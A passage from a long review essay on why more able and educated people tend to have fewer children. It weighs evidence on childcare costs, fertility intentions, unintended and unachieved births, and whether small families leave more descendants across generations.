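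Jones and colleagues had seen no such upturn in earlier American data. Both findings can be right, because well-paid Americans' earnings had risen faster than those of childcare workers, making childcare cheaper relative to their pay. Delia Furtado's *Fertility Responses of High-Skilled Native Women to Immigrant Inflows* (2016) found further support. In American cities where more immigrants arrived, increasing the supply of childcare workers, highly educated US-born women were more likely to have a baby.

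However, the rates that Hazan and Zoabi used overstate births among women with advanced degrees. They add up the births at each age of women who already hold the degree. Many women wait until they finish studying to have a baby, so their earlier years, when they have few children, count towards a lower level of education. Suppose every woman takes an advanced degree at 30, has no children before then and has 1.7 afterwards. Women with the degree would have a high birth rate, while women in their twenties, whom the survey classes as college graduates, would appear to have almost no children. Counts of American women's children at 40 or 45 avoid this problem and show little sign that the gap between graduates and others is closing, though they do not separate out advanced degrees.

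### Women's jobs and birth rates across countries

Among rich countries, those where more women had jobs had lower birth rates in 1980 but higher ones by 2000. In *The Economics of Fertility: A New Era*, Doepke, Hannusch, Kindermann and Tertilt (2022) use this reversal to argue that the older economic models no longer describe rich countries well. They think birth rates now depend on how easily women can combine a career with a family, which may be harder in Italy than in Denmark. They emphasise family policy, fathers who share the work, social norms that accept working mothers, and flexible jobs.

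Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Denmark differs from Italy in many ways other than childcare. Tomas Kögel argued in 2004 that within each country the relationship between women's employment and births was still negative, though it had weakened. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that between 2002 and 2018 birth rates generally rose in countries where women's or men's employment rose. So the reversal is not only a result of which countries are compared, though a good economy could raise both jobs and births.

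Since the early 2010s, birth rates have fallen in many rich countries even when their economies were doing well. In Norway the annual rate fell from 1.98 children per woman in 2009 to 1.40 in 2023, despite low unemployment and cheap day care. Bratsberg and colleagues cite a review by Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart, who conclude that Norway's policy changes should have raised births if nothing else had changed. The OECD suggests that perceptions, norms and attitudes may have made young adults want children less, but warns that these are hard to measure.

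Some of this fall may be postponement. Even so, cheap childcare has not kept birth rates high, and time costs do not obviously explain such a steep drop in the countries where combining work and children is easiest. Time costs are better at explaining differences in family size between groups than the overall level of births. They help explain why men and women differ, why the negative gradient among women has faded most in countries that subsidise childcare, and why it was strong in the decades when mothers had to give up their jobs. Kolk expects the positive link between income and family size to spread to more countries, and *Income and fertility*, an article in the demographers' magazine N-IUSSP, cites recent American and Finnish studies in support.

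### Telling costs from goals

The divergence argument is that abler people move further away from having children, so a fall in births at every level of ability does not support it. If a country fully replaced the pay and promotions that mothers lost, abler women would have higher incomes without a higher cost per child. On the time-cost argument, they would then have at least as many children as other women. If they still had fewer, that would support the divergence argument, and differences in goals or in finding a partner would be the likelier explanation.

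The German reform shows how researchers could run such a test, but they would need women's test scores from youth as well as their education, and would have to follow the women long enough to count all their children. They would also need to compare women with similar chances of finding a partner, perhaps by studying second and third births among couples already together when the reform began. Accounting for leave pay alone would not be enough, since a mother on full pay may still miss a promotion. Researchers who ignored this could mistake the effect of the lasting damage a break does to a career for a weaker wish for children.

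## Planned, unplanned and unachieved births

Even if abler people earned the same as others and were equally likely to find partners, they could have smaller families because they want fewer children, have fewer by accident, or more often fail to have the children they want. The divergence argument is about goals, so it holds only if abler people want fewer. To separate these causes, researchers ask young people how many children they want, ask mothers whether they planned each birth, and count everyone's children about twenty years later.

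### Wishes at 23 and children at 47

The most direct evidence about ability and the wish for children comes from the British cohort born in 1958. Interviewers asked its members at 23 whether they intended to have any children, and at 47 whether they had any. Kanazawa compared the answers with the members' childhood test scores in *Intelligence and childlessness*.

| Average childhood IQ | Women | Men |
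|---|---|---|
| Intended at 23 to have children | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Intended at 23 to have none | 105.5 | 104.4 |
| Had children by 47 | 101.7 | 103.0 |
| Had no children by 47 | 105.3 | 102.2 |

An extra 15 IQ points went with 35% lower odds of intending to have children among women, and 27% lower odds among men. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so when nearly everybody gives the same answer, a large change in the odds can be a small change in the percentage. About 90% of the women intended to have children, and 35% lower odds would bring that down to 85%.

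The same 15 extra IQ points went with 25% lower odds of ever becoming a mother, a fall from about 83% of women to 79%. There was no such link among men. KSL's *Intelligent women less likely to have children, study claims*, a news report on Kanazawa's book about the same cohort, described the 25% as a fall in women's desire for children.

Intentions at 23 were a poor guide to whether people later had children. The averages and correlations in Kanazawa's appendix imply that roughly half of the women and 60% of the men who had intended to stay childless became parents, and that about seven in ten of the women who were childless at 47 had intended at 23 to have children. On these figures, the difference in intentions between abler and less able women accounts for only about a third of the extra childlessness among abler women. The rest must come from what happened after 23, or from wishes that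 a yes-or-no question missed. Among men, the difference in intentions was not matched by any difference in the number who became fathers.

Some of Kanazawa's checks are weak. He allows for the number of times people had married, but his appendix gives an average of 0.011 marriages per woman. Most people of that generation married at least once, so the measure must be faulty. He also allows for earnings at 23, which had a correlation of only 0.05 with earnings at 33. When he instead used average earnings at four ages up to 47, the link between women's scores and childlessness was no longer statistically significant, and abler men became significantly more likely to be fathers. He replies that childless women earn more because they have more time for their careers. That is a fair point, but it means neither earnings measure can show whether careers explain the result.

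Only 55% of the original babies took part in every round of the study, and those who dropped out had scored almost six points lower. Abler people and parents were both more likely to stay, which probably biased the test towards finding that abler people are less likely to have children, not against it as Kanazawa argues. If ability and parenthood each help to keep people in a study, the low scorers who remain include unusually many parents, so abler people will seem slightly less likely to be parents even if the two are unrelated. The differences in staying were small, so this bias probably was too.

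Women who earned more at 23 were also less likely to want children, while men who earned more were more likely to want them. The time-cost argument predicts this difference, but the divergence argument does not. After Kanazawa allowed for earnings, religion and family background, the link between ability and wanting children was only borderline for women and disappeared for men, although missing answers had by then more than halved his sample.

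### How many children women want

Other researchers have found little difference by education in how many children women want. Musick, England and colleagues (2007), in *Education Differences in Intended and Unintended Fertility*, used the American government survey that Meisenberg analysed. In 1979 its interviewers asked nearly 4,000 Black and white women aged 14 to 21 how many children they wanted. The median answer was two at every level of schooling the women went on to reach. Those who later graduated from college wanted slightly more children on average than those who never finished high school.

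Older surveys gave similar results. Judith Blake collected American surveys from the 1930s to the 1960s and found that people of different social classes wanted about the same number of children, except that those at the very bottom wanted slightly more. Lynn, who expected ability to lower family size, reported in 1999 that women's test scores were almost uncorrelated with the number of children they considered ideal. In European surveys from the 1990s, highly educated women in their late twenties were no more likely than others to want few or no children.

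Poorer women may value children more, even if they don't want larger families. Musick and colleagues cite interviews in which poor unmarried mothers described their children as the greatest source of meaning in their lives. They also cite a survey in which people with little schooling were far more likely to call a life without children meaningless.

Kanazawa's result is compatible with these findings. Even if more of the abler women intend to have no children, their average can match that of a group in which nearly everyone wants two, provided the rest of them want three. But if the averages are equal, wishes stated in youth cannot explain why one group ends up with fewer children.

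### Births that came by accident

American researchers noticed in the 1960s that poor women had a larger share of unwanted births. Udry and Bauman, in *Unwanted Fertility and the Use of Contraception*, describe the usual explanation, that poor couples saw doctors less often and so relied on less dependable contraceptives from the drugstore. The federal government subsidised family planning services on that reasoning.

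In 1978 Richard Udry compared urban white women who used contraceptives of similar theoretical effectiveness. The figures usually quoted from his study are that 3% of women with high intelligence scores, 8% of the middle group and 11% of the low scorers had an unwanted birth within three years. He attributed the low scorers' extra births to failures with temporary methods that doctors supplied. Since the women already had these methods, access could not explain the difference, which left how they used them as the likely explanation. Meisenberg (2010) notes that the women were married and mostly still having children, and that the link between ability and family size held when Udry controlled for education.

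Udry concluded that low scorers needed to make more use of permanent contraception, an uncomfortable recommendation in a country whose states had forcibly sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of them for supposed low intelligence. Implants and modern coils now work for years without the user having to remember them, and a doctor can remove them.

Musick and colleagues sorted births by what the mother said she had felt just before she became pregnant. They called a birth intended if she had wanted to become pregnant then or did not mind. A birth was mistimed if she had wanted a child at some point but not yet, and unwanted if she had wanted no more children at all. They found the following averages per woman at ages 39 to 46, alongside the number the same groups had wanted in their youth:

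| | White, no high school diploma | White, college graduate | Black, no high school diploma | Black, college graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted at 14–21 | 2.40 | 2.61 | 2.02 | 2.68 |
| Intended births | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| Mistimed births | 0.56 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Unwanted births | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| All births | 2.06 | 1.61 | 3.26 | 1.47 |

Among white women, the two groups had almost the same number of intended births, and unintended births accounted for nearly the whole difference. Because early births might have cut some women's schooling short, Musick and colleagues repeated the analysis using the education each woman could have expected, given her test scores, plans and family background. They again found that most of the gap came from unintended births.

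In *Fifty Years of Unintended Births*, Hayford and Guzzo (2016) compared ten American surveys covering more than 50 years. They found it puzzling that differences in unintended births by education had persisted, because demographers had expected them to shrink. In 2001, 40% of births to women without a high school diploma were unintended, compared with 10% of births to college graduates.

Udry's rates cannot have applied to this later generation for long. If they had lasted for fifteen years, low scorers would have had about 0.4 more unwanted births on average than high scorers. Among the white women in the table, the least educated had only 0.09 more than graduates over their lifetimes. By then many couples chose sterilisation soon after the last child they wanted, which limited the time in which the pill could fail.

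### Why accidents are more common among the less educated

Musick and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data, but they discuss several possibilities. Cost seems a small barrier to contraception. In a survey of low-income women who did not want to become pregnant, only about 9% of those who used no contraception mentioned cost or availability. Cost seems to matter more for abortion. When North Carolina's annual fund for poor women's abortions ran out, abortions fell and births rose.

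Some births that surveys count as unintended may be partly wanted. In interviews, poor women said the right time to have a child was after marriage, with a steady income and a house. When none of that seemed likely, some stopped using contraception and left pregnancy to chance. A survey would class many of the resulting births as mistimed, though the mothers often welcomed them.

Less educated women may also use contraception less consistently because they believe less strongly that their actions matter, or have less of the self-discipline needed to take a daily pill. This explanation is the closest to Caplan's argument about foresight. Interviews with unmarried low-income parents support it. In about a quarter of the pregnancies, the couple had used no contraception even though neither partner had wanted a child even half-heartedly. But when Musick and colleagues controlled for how much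 control women felt they had over their lives, the gap by education remained.

*Best of Intentions* disputes the self-control explanation. Using the same government survey, it finds that among mothers with similar educational disadvantages in early life, those with less schooling are no more likely to describe a birth as unintended. It argues that a woman's early prospects affect how much the exact timing of a birth matters to her.

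Japanese data suggest that timing matters more to some women than to others. Raymo, Musick and Iwasawa (2014), in *Gender Equity, Opportunity Costs of Parenthood, and Educational Differences*, found that among married Japanese women, university graduates were more likely than others to have had an unintended first birth, the reverse of the American pattern. A graduate who plans to have a baby after her next promotion will call one that arrives a year early mistimed, while a woman with no such plan may give the timing no thought. If ability or schooling alone gave women better control over births, Japanese graduates should have had fewer unintended births too.

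### Children who never came

A gap in family size can appear between groups with identical wishes. Suppose that 100 women who start their families at about 23 and 100 who start at about 33 all want two children:

| Out of 100 women | Early starters | Late starters |
|---|---|---|
| Had the two they wanted | 75 | 70 |
| Had a third by accident | 15 | 5 |
| Had one, and the second never came | 5 | 15 |
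| Had none, because the first never came | 5 | 10 |
| Average number of children | 2.0 | 1.7 |

In this invented example, late starters average 0.3 fewer children than early starters. Fewer accidental births account for a third of the gap, and more failed attempts to have a child account for the rest. Both causes also affect real family sizes. A woman's chance of conceiving falls slowly in her early thirties and much faster in her late thirties, while miscarriages become more common. Late starters also have less time to recover from a divorce or find another partner. Early starters have more years after their last wanted child in which contraception can fail.

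The American figures can be read the same way. A mistimed birth is a child the mother wanted eventually, so it raises her final total only if she would otherwise never have had that child. A woman who wanted two children and had both too soon has two unintended births but the number of children she wanted. White women without a diploma had, on average, 1.94 intended and mistimed births combined, about half a child fewer than they had wanted when they were young. White graduates had 1.57, one child fewer than they had wanted.

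Musick and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to unintended births because they count mistimed births separately from intended ones. But mistimed births had already brought the less educated women closer to their target family size, so these women needed fewer intended births to reach it. Unwanted births account for only about 0.09 of the 0.45 gap between the two white groups. If graduates had reached their targets, they would have had the larger families.

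Among Black women, control over births matters more. Unwanted births account for 0.70 of the 1.79-child gap, and women without a diploma had well over one child more than they had wanted as teenagers. But here too, graduates fell well short of the number they had wanted, by more than one child. The figures for both racial groups are rough, since each included only about 120 women without a diploma. About 15% of the whole sample already had a child when they said how many they wanted.

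Martin and Musick (2010), in *Unmet Fertility Expectations, Education, and Fertility Postponement among U.S. Women*, compared how many children women in a survey expected in 1982 with how many they had by 2006. About 23% had more than they expected and 42% had fewer. Expectations differed very little by education, but graduates were especially likely to have fewer children than they expected.

European women also have fewer children than they plan. Interviewers in 19 European countries and the United States, mostly in the 1990s, asked women in their early twenties how many children they intended to have. By age 40, women of the same birth years had fewer than that on average in every country. The shortfall was over 0.6 of a child in Italy, Spain and Greece. In most countries with figures by education, it was largest among highly educated women. In Spain and Switzerland it was about 0.9 for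 highly educated women and 0.3 for the least educated, while in Norway, Germany and Austria it was below 0.3 at all levels of education.

In that comparison, American women at every level of schooling fell short by a similar amount, about 0.4 to 0.5 children, which does not match the results from the government survey. This may be because the figures by schooling come from women interviewed at 25 to 29, when many of the less educated already had children, some of them unplanned. Their stated totals included those children, so births that would have exceeded their intentions at 18 no longer did. The averages also come from different women at each date, so women who had more children than they intended can offset those who had fewer.

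### Failing to have children, or changing one's mind

A woman who wanted three children at 18 and has one at 45 may have tried for more without success, or she may have decided that one was enough. An answer given at 18 can also reflect little more than an idea of what a normal family is. If abler women more often come to want fewer children as they find other things to do, the divergence argument could still be right about them, but only later in life.

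Differences between countries make this unlikely to be the main reason. In Austria, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain, the share of highly educated women who remained childless was 18 to 26 percentage points higher than the share who had intended to. In Norway and Belgium, highly educated women were hardly further from their intentions than other women. Education and ability should affect women's goals similarly in Spain and Norway, but day care and mothers' job prospects differ between the two countries. *Heterogeneity in realization of short-term fertility intentions across Europe* (Spéder and Bálint, 2025) similarly reports that people more often have the children they plan to have soon where jobs are stable, inflation is low and the welfare state is strong. Still, people can adjust their wishes to what they think is possible, so some of the women who faced these obstacles may have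 stopped wanting another child.

The time-cost argument fits the differences between countries, but Musick and colleagues found no evidence for it in American wages. They compared white women with the same schooling and found that those on $14.30 an hour had 0.14 more intended births than those on $7.85. Allowing for the husband's income made little difference. Neither current wages nor average wages over a woman's working life explained the gap between education groups. Hourly wages may be a poor measure of what a career break costs. Musick and colleagues suspect that graduates have fewer children than they wanted because they marry and start families late, and then find it hard to combine paid work with raising children.

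On this evidence, unachieved births explain more of the education gap in family size than either better control over births or differences in the number of children wanted, at least among white American women and in much of southern Europe. Better control explains a good part of the gap among Black American women, and it explains why less educated women start having children earlier. Caplan's idea that foresight keeps families small is partly right, because foresight helps women avoid a baby at 19, but the women who planned most carefully often ended up furthest from the family size they had planned.

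Most of this evidence is about schooling, and the evidence on ability itself is more limited. Udry studied only married women over a few years, and interviewers did not ask the British cohort about their intentions again after age 23. Most of the childless women in that cohort had once intended to have children, but there is no record of whether the abler ones had tried and failed or had changed their minds.

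## Whether smaller families leave more descendants

The divergence and time-cost arguments give different reasons why abler people might have fewer children, but both imply that small families reduce evolutionary fitness. A third view is that able parents have fewer children so that they can invest more in each, and that the advantages they pass on bring them more descendants after a few generations. If so, small families are consistent with what natural selection favours, and researchers who count children but not later descendants stop too soon.

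### Birds, foragers and heirs

The idea that smaller families may leave more descendants comes from the study of birds. A pair that can find food for four chicks may raise all four, but if it hatches eight, the chicks go hungry and perhaps only two survive. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, report that birds in changeable conditions adjust the number of eggs they lay in ways that tend to maximise the number of surviving young. Mace similarly argues in *When not to have another baby* that an imaginary "Darwinian demon" that bred as fast as it could would fail in the real world.

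The reasoning applies to any parents with limited resources. Suppose they have an amount *M* to spend on their children and spend *e* on each, so that they have *M*/*e* children. If each child goes on to have *g*(*e*) children, the number of grandchildren is

$$G = \frac{M}{e}\,g(e)$$

Having fewer children and spending more on each raises the number of grandchildren, *G*, only if spending 1% more on a child increases the number of children that child goes on to have by more than 1%. A couple who have two children instead of four will have as many grandchildren only if each of the two has twice as many children as each of the four would have had.

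Smaller families can easily leave more descendants than larger ones where many children die young. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow Finnish families over three generations in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless women, each further birth added fewer grandchildren than the one before. The researchers found no such decline among landowning women.

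Kaplan and colleagues argue that humans evolved to make this trade-off with unusual care because finding food took great skill. Young chimpanzees can feed themselves from about the age of six. The children of hunter-gatherers eat more than they bring in until their late teens or later, and adults do not reach their peak at getting the hardest foods until their mid-thirties. Parents who adjusted their help to how much their children gained from learning would have left more descendants. Some of this adjustment was biological, since a woman conceives less easily while she is breastfeeding or short of food.

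In a modern economy, skill pays more than ever and almost no children die, so the same tendencies lead parents to spend heavily on schooling and have few children. This may affect well-off parents most. The state pays for basic schooling however many children a family has, but parents pay for tutors and private schools themselves, so each extra child leaves less for the others.

Kaplan and his colleagues do not hold the third view, though he is often associated with it. They think modern parents have fewer children than would maximise their descendants, because money broke the old link between a family's resources and its births. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) suggest that this link may have begun to break when people first had wealth to inherit. Among herders, men seem to marry fewer wives than their wealth would allow, so that each child gets a larger share of the animals. Portuguese nobles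 of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries limited who could inherit to protect the estate, favouring sons over daughters and the first-born over later children.

The third view holds only if protecting the estate eventually gives the family more descendants. Several theorists, including Boone and Kessler, and Rogers, have built models in which it could. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that this work was theoretical and did not study what people do.

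### Counting grandchildren

In an early test in 1995, Kaplan, Lancaster and two colleagues used interviews with about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If the third view were right, men with moderately small families should have had the most grandchildren. Children from smaller families did get more education and higher incomes, but they did not have more children of their own, so men with fewer children had fewer grandchildren. The study covered only men and counted descendants only as far as grandchildren, but under the third view the advantage of a small family could appear in later generations.

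Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed descendants for longer. They used registers to trace the descendants, up to 2009, of 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They also knew the occupation of each person's parents and how many children the parents had.

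Small families brought the social advantages that the third view predicts. People with at most one sibling had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university, and had higher incomes. The advantage in education was largest for children of well-off parents, and a small advantage remained among the great-grandchildren of the original parents.

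The advantages of growing up in a small family did not lead to more descendants. Children from small families were no more likely than others to marry or to have large families. People from families of seven or more children had about as many children each as people from families of one or two, and slightly more grandchildren. Parents of seven or more had at least three and a half times as many children as parents of one or two, so they also had several times as many grandchildren.

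The researchers then compared the number of children each Uppsala person had with an estimate of that person's long-run genetic contribution. They used Swedish birth and death rates to estimate how many more children each living descendant would have. They multiplied this by the share of genes the descendant would have inherited from the Uppsala ancestor, which is a half for a child and a quarter for a grandchild. A granddaughter likely to have 1.6 more children therefore adds 0.4 to the estimate.

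The correlation between number of children and this estimate was 0.84, but it was bound to be high because people with no children have no descendants. Better evidence is that the estimate rose in a nearly straight line with each extra child, with no peak at a moderate family size and no levelling off among the largest families. This was true of people from both well-off and poorer homes.

People who choose to have five children may differ from people who choose two, perhaps in health or in the help they get from relatives. The straight line therefore does not prove that a particular couple with two children would have had more descendants by having five. But if smaller families generally led to more descendants in the long run, some sign of it should have appeared.

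### Evidence from twins and genetic scores

Genetic variants that lead people to have many children might also lead those children to reproduce poorly. *Perfect genetic correlation between number of offspring and grandoffspring* (Zietsch, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16,268 Swedish twins. Fraternal twins share only about half their genes, so researchers can estimate how far genes account for a trait from how much more alike identical twins are. Genetic differences accounted for 24% of the variation in number of children and 16% of the variation in number of grandchildren, and the genetic influences on the two overlapped completely.

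The overlap rules out the third view, which requires that people with many siblings have so few children themselves that their parents end up with fewer grandchildren. A smaller effect is still possible. If genetic variants that added 10% more children also reduced each child's own family by 3%, the genetic correlation would still be perfect. The twins were born in Sweden from 1915 to 1929, as the Uppsala people were, so the two studies describe the same generation. Most of its members had their children around the time of the baby boom, and people born later may have differed.

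Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui used the number of siblings that British participants reported to work out their parents' reproductive success relative to other parents. The parents' relative success had a correlation of 0.1 with the participants' own. Under the third view, people from small families should have more children than everyone else, which would make the correlation negative. A weak positive correlation could still hide some harm from having many siblings, if parents who like large families pass that liking on. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* found no correlation between how many children Icelanders born between 1700 and 1919 had and how many their parents had. People with more children still had more grandchildren, with a correlation of 0.63.

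In the American study, Hugh-Jones and Edwards examined the same 68 polygenic scores in the generations before and after the participants. For the parents' generation, they counted each participant's living siblings. For the children's generation, they divided each participant's number of grandchildren by their number of children, and included only people whose oldest child had reached 40.

Scores associated with more schooling were also associated with fewer siblings, fewer children and fewer grandchildren per child. The last result is evidence against the idea that able parents gained descendants by raising a few well-prepared children. If they had, those children should have had larger families than their peers, but they had smaller ones.

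The direction of selection on individual scores was also fairly stable. The scores' links to number of siblings correlated at 0.53 with their links to number of children, and the figure for the next generation was 0.48. All these estimates are imprecise, and among Black participants the researchers could not distinguish the results for siblings and grandchildren from chance. The count of grandchildren is probably also slightly biased against high scorers, because they have children later and more of their sons and daughters were still of childbearing age.

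### How much later births matter

Even if two families have the same number of children in each generation, the one that has them later goes through fewer generations in a century. Suppose two family lines begin with 100 people each. In the early line, people have their children at 25 on average, and in the late line at 30. After 150 years, the early line has gone through six generations and the late line through five. If every child grows up and has a family of the same size, the newest generation contains these numbers of people:

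| Children per couple | Early line | Late line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 299 | 249 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.6 | 26 | 33 |

Late births slow a family line's growth but, as Kolk and Barclay pointed out, they also slow its decline if it is shrinking. Goodman and colleagues therefore warn that in countries where birth rates are below replacement, as they now are in most rich countries, having children early may only make a line die out sooner.

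Having children five years later affects the number of descendants much less than family size does. If couples in the early line have 2.4 children on average, couples in the late line need about 2.49 to keep up, a difference of less than a tenth of a child. By comparison, American women born in the late 1970s who had no degree had on average a third of a child more than graduates.

Among the Uppsala people, those from better-off homes had their first child at 27.2 on average, compared with 25.8 for the rest, and their children and grandchildren also started later. The better-off had slightly more grandchildren but fewer great-grandchildren by 2009. They may not have fewer in the end, because many great-grandchildren had yet to be born, mostly in families that started late. Counting on a fixed date exaggerates how much having children late reduces the number of descendants, much as counting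 people's children when they are 30 does.

### Whether wealth could pay off in a crisis

Defenders of the third view can reply that all these studies come from peaceful countries where nearly every child survives. Wealth may matter most in rare disasters, such as famines, wars and epidemics, when richer families can buy food or leave. In Boone and Kessler's model, a line that stays small and rich falls behind in numbers in ordinary times and catches up when disasters kill people in other lines.

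The disasters would have to be severe. Suppose rich couples have 2.0 children in each generation and other couples have 2.2. If both groups start at the same size, after ten generations, or nearly three centuries, the others' lines would be 2.6 times as large as the rich lines. To make up the difference in one crisis, the rich would have to survive at 2.6 times the rate of everyone else, for example 80% against 31%. If such a crisis came once in twenty generations, they would have to survive at 6.7 times the rate.

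Families would also have to stay rich until the crisis came. In Uppsala, the original parents' number of children explained 2.0% of the variation in their children's education, 1.1% in their grandchildren's and 0.3% in their great-grandchildren's. One couple having a small family would protect hardly any of their descendants ten generations later, so each generation would have to keep its family small too, and would fall a little further behind larger families in number of descendants each time.

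Status passes down reliably in some animals. *The legacy of privilege*, a study of spotted hyenas, which inherit their mother's social rank, found that an animal's number of grandoffspring predicted its long-term genetic contribution better than its number of offspring did. The same was true of people in Uppsala, where estimated long-term genetic contribution had a correlation of 0.97 with number of grandchildren and 0.84 with number of children. But inherited rank helps hyenas leave more young in ordinary years, whereas a privileged upbringing in Uppsala brought little such benefit after the first generation.

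Able people with small families might also help their relatives to have more children. The Uppsala estimate counts only a person's own descendants, so it would leave out the help a childless aunt gave by paying for her nephew's house. A niece or nephew carries half as many of a person's genes as a child does, so her help would have to lead to two extra nieces or nephews to replace one child of her own. Researchers could use existing registers to check whether people with prosperous, childless aunts and uncles have larger families.

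The Uppsala records cannot be used to test the claim about crises in the same way, because they cover less than a century in a country that stayed out of both world wars. A fair test would need family records that span several disasters, with enough information to separate families that were rich because they had few children from families that were rich for other reasons. The type of disaster would also matter, since revolutions and invasions can be more dangerous for the rich than for the poor.
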